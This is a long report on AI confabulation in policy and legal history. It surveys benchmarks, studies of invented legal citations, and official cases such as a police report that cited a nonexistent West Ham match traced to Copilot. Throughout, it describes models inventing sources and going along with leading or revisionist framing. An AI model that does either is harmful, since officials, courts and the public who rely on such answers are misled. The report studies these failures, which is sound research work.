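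Asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because a model that was wrong tended to make the same mistake each time. So when an assistant gives an official the same account three times, the repetition is weaker evidence that the account is accurate than it may seem.

All 40 studies are prominent, and Yanjie He chose them partly because they were likely to be in the training data. Accuracy did not rise with citation count, but fame may still matter, because the set includes no obscure studies. Questions about an internal evaluation of a minor programme would be much harder. Multiple-choice questions also cannot test for invented sources or false accounts of how a policy worked.

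### When the question favours an answer

Even a fairly mild hint in a question can push a model towards a false answer. In the last prompt in the table above, the hint was that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference and that other trends had driven the changes. The paper calls this a fictitious consensus, although "some analysts" is weaker than that. Accuracy on directional questions fell from 72 percent with the plain question to 34.2 percent with the hint, about the same as guessing. The overall accuracy of 57.1 percent understates the effect, because the hint happened to agree with the correct answer to the yes-or-no questions.

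The prompt was also confusing. It contained two yes-or-no questions, whether the model agreed with the analysts and whether the outcome would have been the same, but the permitted answers were increase, decrease or no significant change. Some models may have had trouble with this format. Still, the wording resembles what an official might type after reading a sceptical briefing.

GPT-5.2, the strongest model, resisted the hint much better than the others. It averaged 94.3 percent on directional questions across all five prompts, so it must have scored at least 71 percent with the hint, even if it answered every question correctly under the other four. The other three models must then have averaged 22 percent or less with the hint, which is below chance and suggests that they usually followed the analysts.

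Ortu and colleagues applied much stronger pressure. In a second set of requests, the user openly wanted the revisionist version, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of a country against false accusations. The share of non-factual responses rose sharply for every model:

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
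| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models with the best neutral scores had little protection against requests to argue one side. But following such a request is different from confabulating. The person who asks for a patriotic speech knows roughly what they will get, and a speechwriter might have good reasons for asking. The text is more likely to mislead someone who later reads it without seeing the request.

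An official's situation usually falls between those in these experiments. Neither study tested a milder hint, such as a remark that the user is drafting the case for repeal, or a question whose premise reverses cause and effect. Together they show that framing can change what a model writes about the past, but they do not measure how often this happens with ordinary policy questions.

Telling a model to act as an expert had opposite effects in two of the tests. In the policy trials, the econometrician prompt lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. On directional questions, 65 percent of the errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change", which suggests the models became too cautious. On the Chinese history questions, a prompt to act as a senior historian raised nearly every model's score.

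The difference probably comes from how the answers were marked. Gao and colleagues gave points for each additional correct detail, so fuller answers scored higher. The policy questions each had one right answer, and adopting an expert tone did not help the models find it. An official who tells an assistant to write as a historian can expect a longer, more scholarly account, but has no particular reason to expect it to be more accurate.

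### Why a policy exists

The PolicyBench test, from *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the origins of current policy. It contains about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policies, nearly all from 2000 or later. Roughly 7,500 of them concern the ideas, interests and institutions behind a policy, including what motivated it and who had a stake in it.

Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered between 56 and 63 percent of these questions correctly for China, and between 58 and 69 percent for the United States. The questions were all multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing alone would get a substantial share right. The models did worse on dates, terms and the names of organisations, answering between 42 and 62 percent correctly for China and between 46 and 59 percent for the United States. They did better when applying a policy to a situation, such as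 calculating a payment.

Bao and colleagues also tested 12 university students, with and without the text of the policies. The text helped a great deal with dates and names but little with questions about ideas, interests and institutions. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that such questions depend on reasoning. Another reason may be that a policy's text often doesn't record why anyone wanted it. Kefauver's argument about prices, for instance, is in his speech and not in the statute.

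Choosing a motive from a list is much easier than writing a history, where the model can also go wrong by inventing a meeting or a report. PolicyBench includes some open-ended questions, and about 2,400 of its questions are on the logic and values behind policies. Two AI judges mark each open-ended answer from 0 to 5 according to how well it matches a reference answer. A reader cannot tell from a mark of 3 whether the model got a date wrong, made up a motive or left out a competing explanation.

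The models in these four studies are no longer the strongest available. In the most recent test, conducted in May 2026 on policy effects, GPT-5.2 already answered 94.5 percent of the counter-intuitive directional questions correctly. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes on famous cases, but their performance on obscure ones is harder to predict.

None of the four studies asked a model for an open-ended explanation of why a particular regulation exists and then checked every part of the answer. Such a test would need both well-known and obscure rules, from the 1962 drug law to a minor reporting threshold, and historians or archivists to establish from the records what can be known about each. Markers would have to check events, motives, causal links and sources separately. The test would also need some rules whose origins nobody recorded, to check whether the model's answer acknowledged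 the gap. The closest research in law is on court cases invented by models, where a marker can at least look up whether the case exists.

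## Tests of invented laws and precedents

A citation to an American court case shows where to find the decision. "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, that the relevant passage is on page 767, and that a federal appeals court issued it in 1993. If a model makes up the case or gives it the wrong name, someone with a good legal database can usually find out quickly. Section numbers serve the same purpose for statutes. Law therefore offers the best measurements of confabulation. Researchers can count invented cases, but they have no database for checking claims about the motives behind regulations.

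*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes five kinds of error in court filings. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, their summary of the work, explains that a database lookup can reveal a case that does not exist or a name that belongs to a different case. Someone has to read the decision to find the other three errors, which are a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a misdescribed decision. A study's error rate can look low or high depending on which of the five it counts.

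### Answers from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew random samples of cases from all three levels of the US federal courts and asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them. The easier questions included whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion. The harder ones were about the holding (the legal point the court decided) or how the case related to another precedent. The models answered without retrieval.

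When the answer could be checked directly, the models were wrong between 58 percent (ChatGPT 4) and 88 percent (Llama 2) of the time. Stanford HAI, an institute at the university where several of the researchers worked, reported that models got holdings wrong at least 75 percent of the time and that most did no better than guessing at how two precedents were related. The models did better on prominent cases, and better on higher courts than on district courts, which fits the theory that models make more mistakes about facts that rarely appear in their training text. All four models are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

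The team had no database of correct holdings, so it asked each model twice and counted an error when the answers contradicted each other. A model that repeated the same false holding would pass. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of these answers by hand, one for each case, choosing answers that had passed where possible. The original method had passed 115 of the 300, but only 42 were right. Repeated answers were not always correct in Yanjie He's policy trials either.

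Dahl and colleagues also put false premises into some questions. The models often accepted these premises and gave plausible but incorrect answers. The researchers mention an earlier incident in which ChatGPT produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority.

### Commercial tools that search the law

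Legal publishers connected models to their own databases and advertised this as a cure for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They compared these with GPT-4 without retrieval.

The team registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 and agreed with the original grades 85 percent of the time.

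Magesh and colleagues graded the content of each answer separately from its sources. They called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply (an "unsupported citation" in earlier sections). They counted false or misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that gave no citation for their main claims.

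| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Practical Law did so mostly because it often didn't answer. Nearly half of its direct answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes.

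The false answers usually cited real cases. Lexis+ AI said that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, citing the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool said that the Federal Communications Commission's policy on "fleeting expletives" was arbitrary and capricious, a ground for overturning an agency's decision, although the Supreme Court had held that it was not. It also said that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued.

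Better search would have prevented only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. It contributed to only 20 percent of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61 percent. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this filter removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

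The tools did best on questions with a false premise. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to no more than 6 percent of any commercial tool's hallucinations. This improves on the earlier results, but some of the premises were easy to reject. One question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. The false claim that thalidomide led Kefauver to open his hearings is much more believable. For false-premise questions alone, the team also gave credit for a refusal that said there were no relevant sources. In a trial before the main test, Practical Law accepted the false premise that Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case and added more false details.

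*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that models have improved greatly since 2024, but that people without legal training may still get answers built on their own mistaken premises. The paper presents this risk as plausible but does not measure it. Many policy staff are in a similar position when they ask about an unfamiliar area of regulation.

Thomson Reuters disputed the findings. The researchers had first published results for Practical Law without testing Westlaw's tool, and a company spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers had used the wrong product for this kind of research. The company had already refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It later granted access, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI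 Study* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, as saying that the tool was approximately 90 percent accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it.

Both figures could be right, since Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and do not claim that their figure is the error rate in everyday use. But they released half of their questions and graded answers, while the vendors had published no comparable results that outsiders could check.

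LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that every linked citation was free of hallucination, not that the tool was perfect. This seems to mean that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case. They note that LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests, so their figures describe these products as they were in 2024.

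### Citations in drafted documents

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether newer models still invent case citations. They collected court filings that contained invented citations, worked out what the filers had probably asked the AI to write, and turned these requests into 92 prompts. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from a GPT-3.5 model of November 2023 to GPT-5.1 of November 2025. The resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a paid one. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

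About 25 percent of the case citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model, released in August 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released 15 months later. This roughly fivefold increase is too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers do not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Newer models cite more obscure cases, but obscurity alone cannot be the reason, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate. The typical case cited by one GPT-4o model had itself been cited 105 times, compared with more than 500 times for GPT-3.5.

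Newer models also put more citations in each document, so readers have more to check. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with 10 citations has about a 49 percent chance of containing at least one invented case, and a document with 20 has about a 74 percent chance, assuming the errors are independent. If the error rate fell from 4 percent to 2 percent while citations per document rose from 10 to 20, each document would still contain 0.4 invented cases on average, and checking it would take twice as many lookups.

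Obscure cases also take longer to look up. For a separate test of automated citation checking, the researchers gathered genuine appeal briefs written before 2022, and searches of CourtListener did not find about 10 percent of their citations. A failed search in a free database is therefore weak evidence that a case is invented.

These rates are far lower than the 58 to 88 percent that Dahl and colleagues found. The models are newer, but the task is also easier in one respect, because a model drafting a document can choose cases it knows well. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) removed that choice. It used about 24,000 test items based on 1,000 real court opinions, and without retrieval even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying the exact citation that belonged in a given place. Policy researchers usually ask about a particular rule, whose history the model may not know well, so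 the 6.57 percent figure could be too low for their questions. It also excludes real cases cited for claims they do not support.

### Precedents and statutes

Models seem to make more mistakes about precedents than about laws. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to essay questions from the exam. A law graduate checked every law and precedent the answers mentioned. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8 percent were false, compared with 66.9 percent of 441 mentions of precedents.

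One likely reason is that the main articles of a civil code are repeated in textbooks, exam answers and thousands of judgments, while many precedents appear in only a few places. The researchers did not measure this, but it fits both the theory of Kalai and colleagues and the earlier results on lower courts.

Part of the gap may come from how the mistakes were counted. Articles of a code are numbered in sequence, so a guessed article number will often be real, while a guessed case number is much less likely to exist. The researchers also gave the models the text of relevant laws for a third of the answers, but no precedents. o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions, so the overall percentages may mostly reflect one model's mistakes.

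Supplying the laws lowered the error rate for all three models. Claude 3 Opus's rate of false mentions, for example, fell from 17.6 percent with sample answers alone to 5.1 percent with the laws as well. In policy research, the wording of a current regulation probably resembles a statute, since many documents repeat it, while the hearings and memos behind it are more like obscure precedents, so an assistant could quote a rule correctly and still be wrong about where it came from.

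### Real sources that do not support the answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that researchers should stop treating invented cases as the main problem. They define a claim as having legal warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is up to date, and carries as much authority as the answer suggests.

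In the main example, a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an assistant whether they have 30 days to appeal. The assistant says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is involved. Someone who got this answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they were still entitled to make.

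Refusing to answer would avoid the false statement but withhold the correct deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore also want to grade whether an assistant should have answered, narrowed its claim, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a premise or declined.

The researchers tested their scheme on 18 short answers to six questions. They wrote the answers themselves and had the wrong ones cite real, relevant sources. The trial therefore shows that graders can distinguish these errors from invented citations, but it does not measure how often real systems make them.

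Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, did test real systems. They gave 3,414 questions on Chinese law to 18 AI agents, meaning systems that search and reason over several steps, and looked for 27 types of error. Nineteen types concern the law and its application to the facts. The other eight concern the process, such as misreading a search result or forgetting the request. Several types match those of Taranukhin and Shwartz, and most have a counterpart in the history of the 1962 drug law:

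| Problem | Legal warrant | LexAgentHallu | Example from the drug law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Existence | Source fabrication | Citing a Senate report that nobody wrote |
| The source does not support the claim | Attribution | Citation–content misapplication | Citing Kefauver's speech as evidence that thalidomide moved him to act |
| The answer gives the source too much authority | Authority status | Hierarchy error | Treating Kefauver's speech as the view of Congress |
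| The source is out of date | Temporality | No separate type | Describing the final law from the bill as introduced, which included compulsory licensing |
| The user's premise is false | False-premise compliance | No separate type | Explaining how thalidomide led to the hearings |

Even the best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a general-purpose set-up called ReAct, made at least one error in 89 percent of its attempts. When systems answered objective questions correctly, 68 percent of those attempts still contained a legal error in the reasoning. The equivalent in policy research would be an assistant that gives the right year for a law but misstates why it was passed.

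The 89 percent figure has two limitations. For questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four tries, so the test is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. An AI model also graded the attempts, checking for 27 types of error, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged each type 5 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one error in about 75 percent of perfect attempts. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole figure, though, because the best system made, on average, 28 percent of the types of legal error that could apply to a question.

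### What applies to the history of rules

Some documents in a regulatory history can also be looked up by standard details. Bills have numbers, American federal rules have page numbers in the Federal Register, and hearings have titles and dates. Models can invent these as they invent cases, and a researcher could count them the same way. None of these studies did, so neither 6.57 percent nor 66.9 percent is an estimate for committee reports. The relative difficulty is more likely to carry over than the rates, with models making fewer errors about famous documents than obscure ones, and fewer about whether a document exists than about what it says.

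The finding that real sources often fail to support an answer probably applies best to policy research. When an American agency publishes a final rule, it usually includes a preamble that summarises the comments it received and responds to them. An assistant could easily cite a real preamble but present a trade association's argument quoted there as the agency's own reason, much as Westlaw's tool confused a company's announcement with a court's decision.

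Legal tests are less useful for questions about why something happened. A court states its holding in a written decision, and a later court can overrule it. No one can settle the dispute between Ellenbogen and McFadyen that way, so an assistant should report both views. Westlaw can put a red flag on a case that is no longer good law, but an official article that gives the wrong origin for a law carries no such warning, and an assistant may retrieve and cite it like any other source.

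## Cases found in official documents

False content from AI has also reached documents that officials used to make or defend decisions. Public records are detailed enough to follow two cases closely. British police described a football match that never took place, and the US health department cited studies that appear not to exist.

### The West Ham match

The English club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests about the war in Gaza. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the match's safety certificate and took advice from a safety advisory group, a panel that heard from the police and included local councillors. On 16 October the group followed West Midlands Police's recommendation and decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend.

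The false match had entered the police's planning six weeks earlier. In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described how this happened. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research the last time Maccabi had played in the UK. The silver commander, the officer who plans the tactics for an operation, received the results by email that day and noted the match in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager mentioned it at a meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy. It then appeared in a written report for the advisory group dated 23 October.

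The report described a match against West Ham United in the UEFA Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. Police planning for a club's fans would naturally look at that club's last visit, so the match was in effect an invented precedent.

Several people could have caught the mistake. In an interim letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure (Cooke, 2026). The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing the report, which the silver commander wrote and the most senior level of the force approved.

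Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, told the Commons that the force had not authorised the use of AI at that stage. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, includes her statement in *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026). She asked why nobody had phoned the Metropolitan Police, London's force, about the West Ham match, since a call would quickly have revealed that there was no such match.

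Guildford then gave MPs two wrong explanations. On 1 December he denied that the force had used an AI search. He blamed "social media scraping", as The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* reported. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. Someone in the force had already told Cooke's inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination". Guildford said he learned about the use of Copilot on 9 January, and wrote to the committee to apologise.

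In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs accepted that the police witness had not intentionally misled them, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The force had given a false history of its own error, which people had produced without using AI.

On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford, according to Hansard's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). Guildford has since retired. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

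### How much the false match mattered

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the October report. Most concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. These are five of the eight:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200 |
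| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report refers to one reported assault on one driver, and fans damaged other vehicles |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The river claim is closer to a typical false history than the West Ham match is, because somebody did go into the water, but the roles were apparently the reverse of those claimed.

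Nobody has publicly established which of the Amsterdam claims came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key ones began with a Copilot query. But Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption", and the Dutch police told Cooke that they had mentioned that figure in connection with a different match, in Paris. The West Midlands officer who spoke to them had turned his handwritten notes into an email and thrown the notes away. Without the notes, investigators could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said or trace every claim to a person or a program.

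The timing suggests that the West Ham match had little effect on the original ban. The advisory group received the written reference to the match a week after it had decided to exclude the fans. Cooke reviewed recordings of the group's earlier meetings and found that the police briefing on 16 October did not include the errors that the later report introduced. He added that these errors would still have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The match may therefore have influenced the police, but there is no evidence that it influenced the group's decision that day.

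Other official accounts are less precise about the order of events. Bradley told the Commons that the match was one of the reasons cited for the ban, and the IOPC announced that the October report "underpinned" the decision. That report was written after the decision of 16 October, so it cannot have caused the ban. It could have helped to keep the ban in place, because the group's chair planned to use it for a completely fresh look at the question. Maccabi did not take up its tickets.

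The Amsterdam claims probably mattered more than the match that made the headlines. According to the committee, the police's view of what had happened in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for their recommendation. On 10 October, six days before the ban, a senior officer sent the group's chair a letter about the disorder there, and the committee understands that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. If AI affected the ban, it more likely did so through this letter.

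Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The force had apparently not consulted police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It also said too little about threats to Maccabi's fans. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were planning to "arm themselves" against them, but Hansard records Bradley as saying that the police did not pass this on to the group.

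The report would still have been misleading without the reference to the West Ham match. The committee found it hard to pinpoint why the inaccurate picture of the fans took hold.

The inquiries could determine whether the match took place, but had more trouble establishing why the advisory group banned the fans. Cooke's team had about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and he found no evidence that political interference or antisemitism had influenced individual officers. The committee looked at the advisory group, which included councillors who had campaigned against the match, and could neither conclude that political pressure caused the decision nor rule it out. Investigators could interview the people involved because the events were only a few months old, but for a regulation from the 1970s they may have only a file.

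### Missing studies in a US grant notice

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It published one notice for programmes with proven results and another for new approaches. Both required applicants to promote "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later the department cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two local governments and two non-profits sued.

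On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the new policy in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). In his one sentence on AI, he wrote that the notices referred to studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the points they were cited for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI.

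The count comes from a declaration filed by the plaintiffs, which states that nobody could find five of the seven cited articles in the places given. Two of the five appeared to be completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals, so someone searching quickly might find a near match and assume the citation contained only a minor error. Cooper quoted this count but did not report checking the articles himself.

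The false references probably did not decide the case. Cooper had several other reasons for thinking the policy unlawful, including its vague terms and HHS's failure to explain why every applicant should promote body literacy. HHS acknowledged in its own notice that there were almost no standards for teaching it. The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper made it without the full record, and the government had said little to defend the policy on its merits.

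HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) described the ruling less exactly, saying that it might block funding cuts. Cooper stopped HHS from applying its new conditions but declined, for the time being, to restore the cancelled grants. A policy researcher who relied on the headline would get the main consequence wrong.

In his own account of the programme, Cooper explained that Congress created it after teenage birth rates began to rise in the mid-2000s. He cited the pages of House and Senate reports where legislators wrote of their concern, so readers can check that motive.

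American administrative law gives officials another reason to get such histories right. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change and explain why it made it. Cooper found that HHS had probably failed to do this. For instance, HHS had cut grants from five years to two, although it had previously argued that a shorter period would not give recipients enough time to build local partnerships. If an assistant misreported an agency's earlier position, staff might repeat this failure without realising it.

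At the hearing, government lawyers suggested softer readings of the new requirements, but Cooper rejected them because courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. Courts would also reject an assistant's plausible guess about why an agency adopted a rule if that explanation appeared nowhere in the record.

### Other government and consultancy documents

Journalists and academics have found false references in several other documents. In some cases the organisation admitted using AI, and in others people inferred it from the errors. An admission doesn't prove that AI caused a particular mistake.

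| Document | False content | How people found it | Consequence | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references did not exist | Journalists checked the references | The minister withdrew the draft | Inferred, including by the minister |
| Deloitte's review of a welfare compliance system for Australia | Invented references and an invented quotation from a judge | An academic read the report | Deloitte corrected it and refunded part of its fee | Admitted |
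| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least four false citations | Journalists checked the references | Deloitte promised corrections | Admitted for a small number of citations |
| The White House's "MAHA Report" on children's health | Several studies did not exist | Journalists checked the references | The government corrected the report | Inferred |
| A report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty | University researchers checked the links | The agency acknowledged shortcomings | Admitted for minor editing |

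These figures are not comparable error rates. The South African count, about 9 percent of the references, is a minimum and covers works that do not exist. ENISA's 5 percent covers faulty footnotes, many of them links that did not work. HealthDay, citing *The Washington Post*, reports at least 21 dead links among the MAHA Report's 522 footnotes, but a link can also break because someone moved a real page.

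The Australian report is the most relevant to institutional history. It concerned a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and discussed an earlier court case over "robodebt", an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report quoted words that did not appear in the judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected report without the quotation and disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o.

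The Australian government said that the corrections did not affect the review's substance or recommendations, and Deloitte likewise stood by its recommendations in Canada. They may have been right, but if a recommendation is just as strong without a reference, the reference gave it little support. Officials who see a long list of footnotes may overestimate how much research supports the advice.

### Why most known cases are false references

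David Reed, an MP, told the Commons that, to his knowledge, the police case was the first in which a public body had used an AI hallucination to make a decision. He could only speak about cases that had become public, so it is unknown how many other hallucinations officials have acted on without anyone noticing.

The known cases include only errors that somebody found and made public, and nobody knows how many official documents now contain AI-generated text, so we cannot use them to work out what proportion of such documents contain errors. Tests of models, such as those on invented court cases, can give an error rate because researchers know how many answers they checked.

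The number of cases found also depends on how easy the error is to catch. Suppose 100 official reports contain an invented reference and another 100 contain a false account of why a rule exists. If readers catch 20 of the invented references but only one of the false accounts, invented references will seem 20 times as common, even though the two errors are equally frequent.

The real difference could easily be that large. A journalist can look up dozens of references in an afternoon, and a cited article that doesn't exist is embarrassing enough to make the news. A false causal claim, like the one about Kefauver's motive, may have no footnote and takes much longer to check. Its author can also still reply that historians disagree. The cases described here include invented studies, an invented quotation and an invented match, but in none of them did someone prove that an AI-written explanation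 of a rule was false.

Most of these documents also had critics with a reason to check them. HHS faced plaintiffs, and the football ban caused a national argument. With help from the Dutch police, a newspaper questioned the police's account of events in Amsterdam, but Copilot's involvement emerged only after a parliamentary inquiry and an inspection. An internal memo on a reporting threshold for small firms would attract no such attention, and its writer might be the only person who sees the AI's answer.

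Courts find more false references partly because opposing lawyers have an incentive to look for them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The total may rise because more people use AI, because lawyers check more carefully or because models make more mistakes, and the count alone does not distinguish between these causes. It also leaves out filings whose invented material nobody noticed.

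Archivists and librarians see some errors that never reach a published document. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that AI tools can invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* that year that about 15 percent of the reference questions her library received by email seemed to come from ChatGPT. Some asked for books or historical records that did not exist. This is one library's estimate of how many questions were AI-generated, not how many contained false references.

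Falls also said that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published article should appear in its journal's index, but a letter could be in an uncatalogued box or in another archive.

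## How officials use stories about the past

A false history affects policy only if an official believes and acts on it. Political scientists have studied how officials use the past in real decisions, and psychologists have run experiments on how jurors, politicians and civil servants weigh evidence. Most of this work isn't about AI. It helps explain why a false history might persuade someone, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

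### Stories about who is to blame

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989), Deborah Stone argued that people treat a bad situation as a political problem only once they believe that human action caused it and could change it. She called the accounts that persuade them "causal stories" and sorted them into four types by whether anyone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result. Neither is true in an accident, while both are true in an intentional story. In an inadvertent story, someone acted deliberately, perhaps carelessly, but did not mean to cause harm. In a mechanical story, someone intended the harm but brought it about through machines or through people who just followed orders.

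The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 show why the type of story matters. If nobody could have known that the solvent was poisonous, the deaths were an accident, and the government might only need to help the families. If the company could have found out but did not check, a law requiring safety tests makes sense. If the company knew, the obvious response is to prosecute it. The FDA historian remarked that a basic literature search would have revealed the danger, which supports the story of carelessness.

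Stone mainly argues that people compete over these stories because each one blames somebody and gives somebody else the authority to fix the problem. Kefauver blamed high drug prices on companies with too little competition, so he wanted to change patent rights. Thalidomide drew attention to testing, which was the FDA's job. Congress dropped Kefauver's compulsory licensing proposal and kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, as we would expect from Stone's theory, though one law is weak evidence for it. An assistant that replaces prices with thalidomide in the story therefore also changes who seems responsible and which remedy seems natural.

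### Choosing a precedent

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they warned against seizing on the first precedent that comes to mind. In 1976, for example, after swine flu killed an American soldier, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic and recommended vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Neustadt and May advised officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list the similarities and differences between the old case and the new one. They also advised asking how an issue arose before deciding what to do about it, which is the sort of question people now put to AI assistants.

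In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argued that historical analogies helped American officials to define the situation, judge what was at stake and compare their options when they decided to intervene in Vietnam in 1965. He drew on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. He disagreed with sceptics, who argue that leaders choose a policy for other reasons and use history only to sell it.

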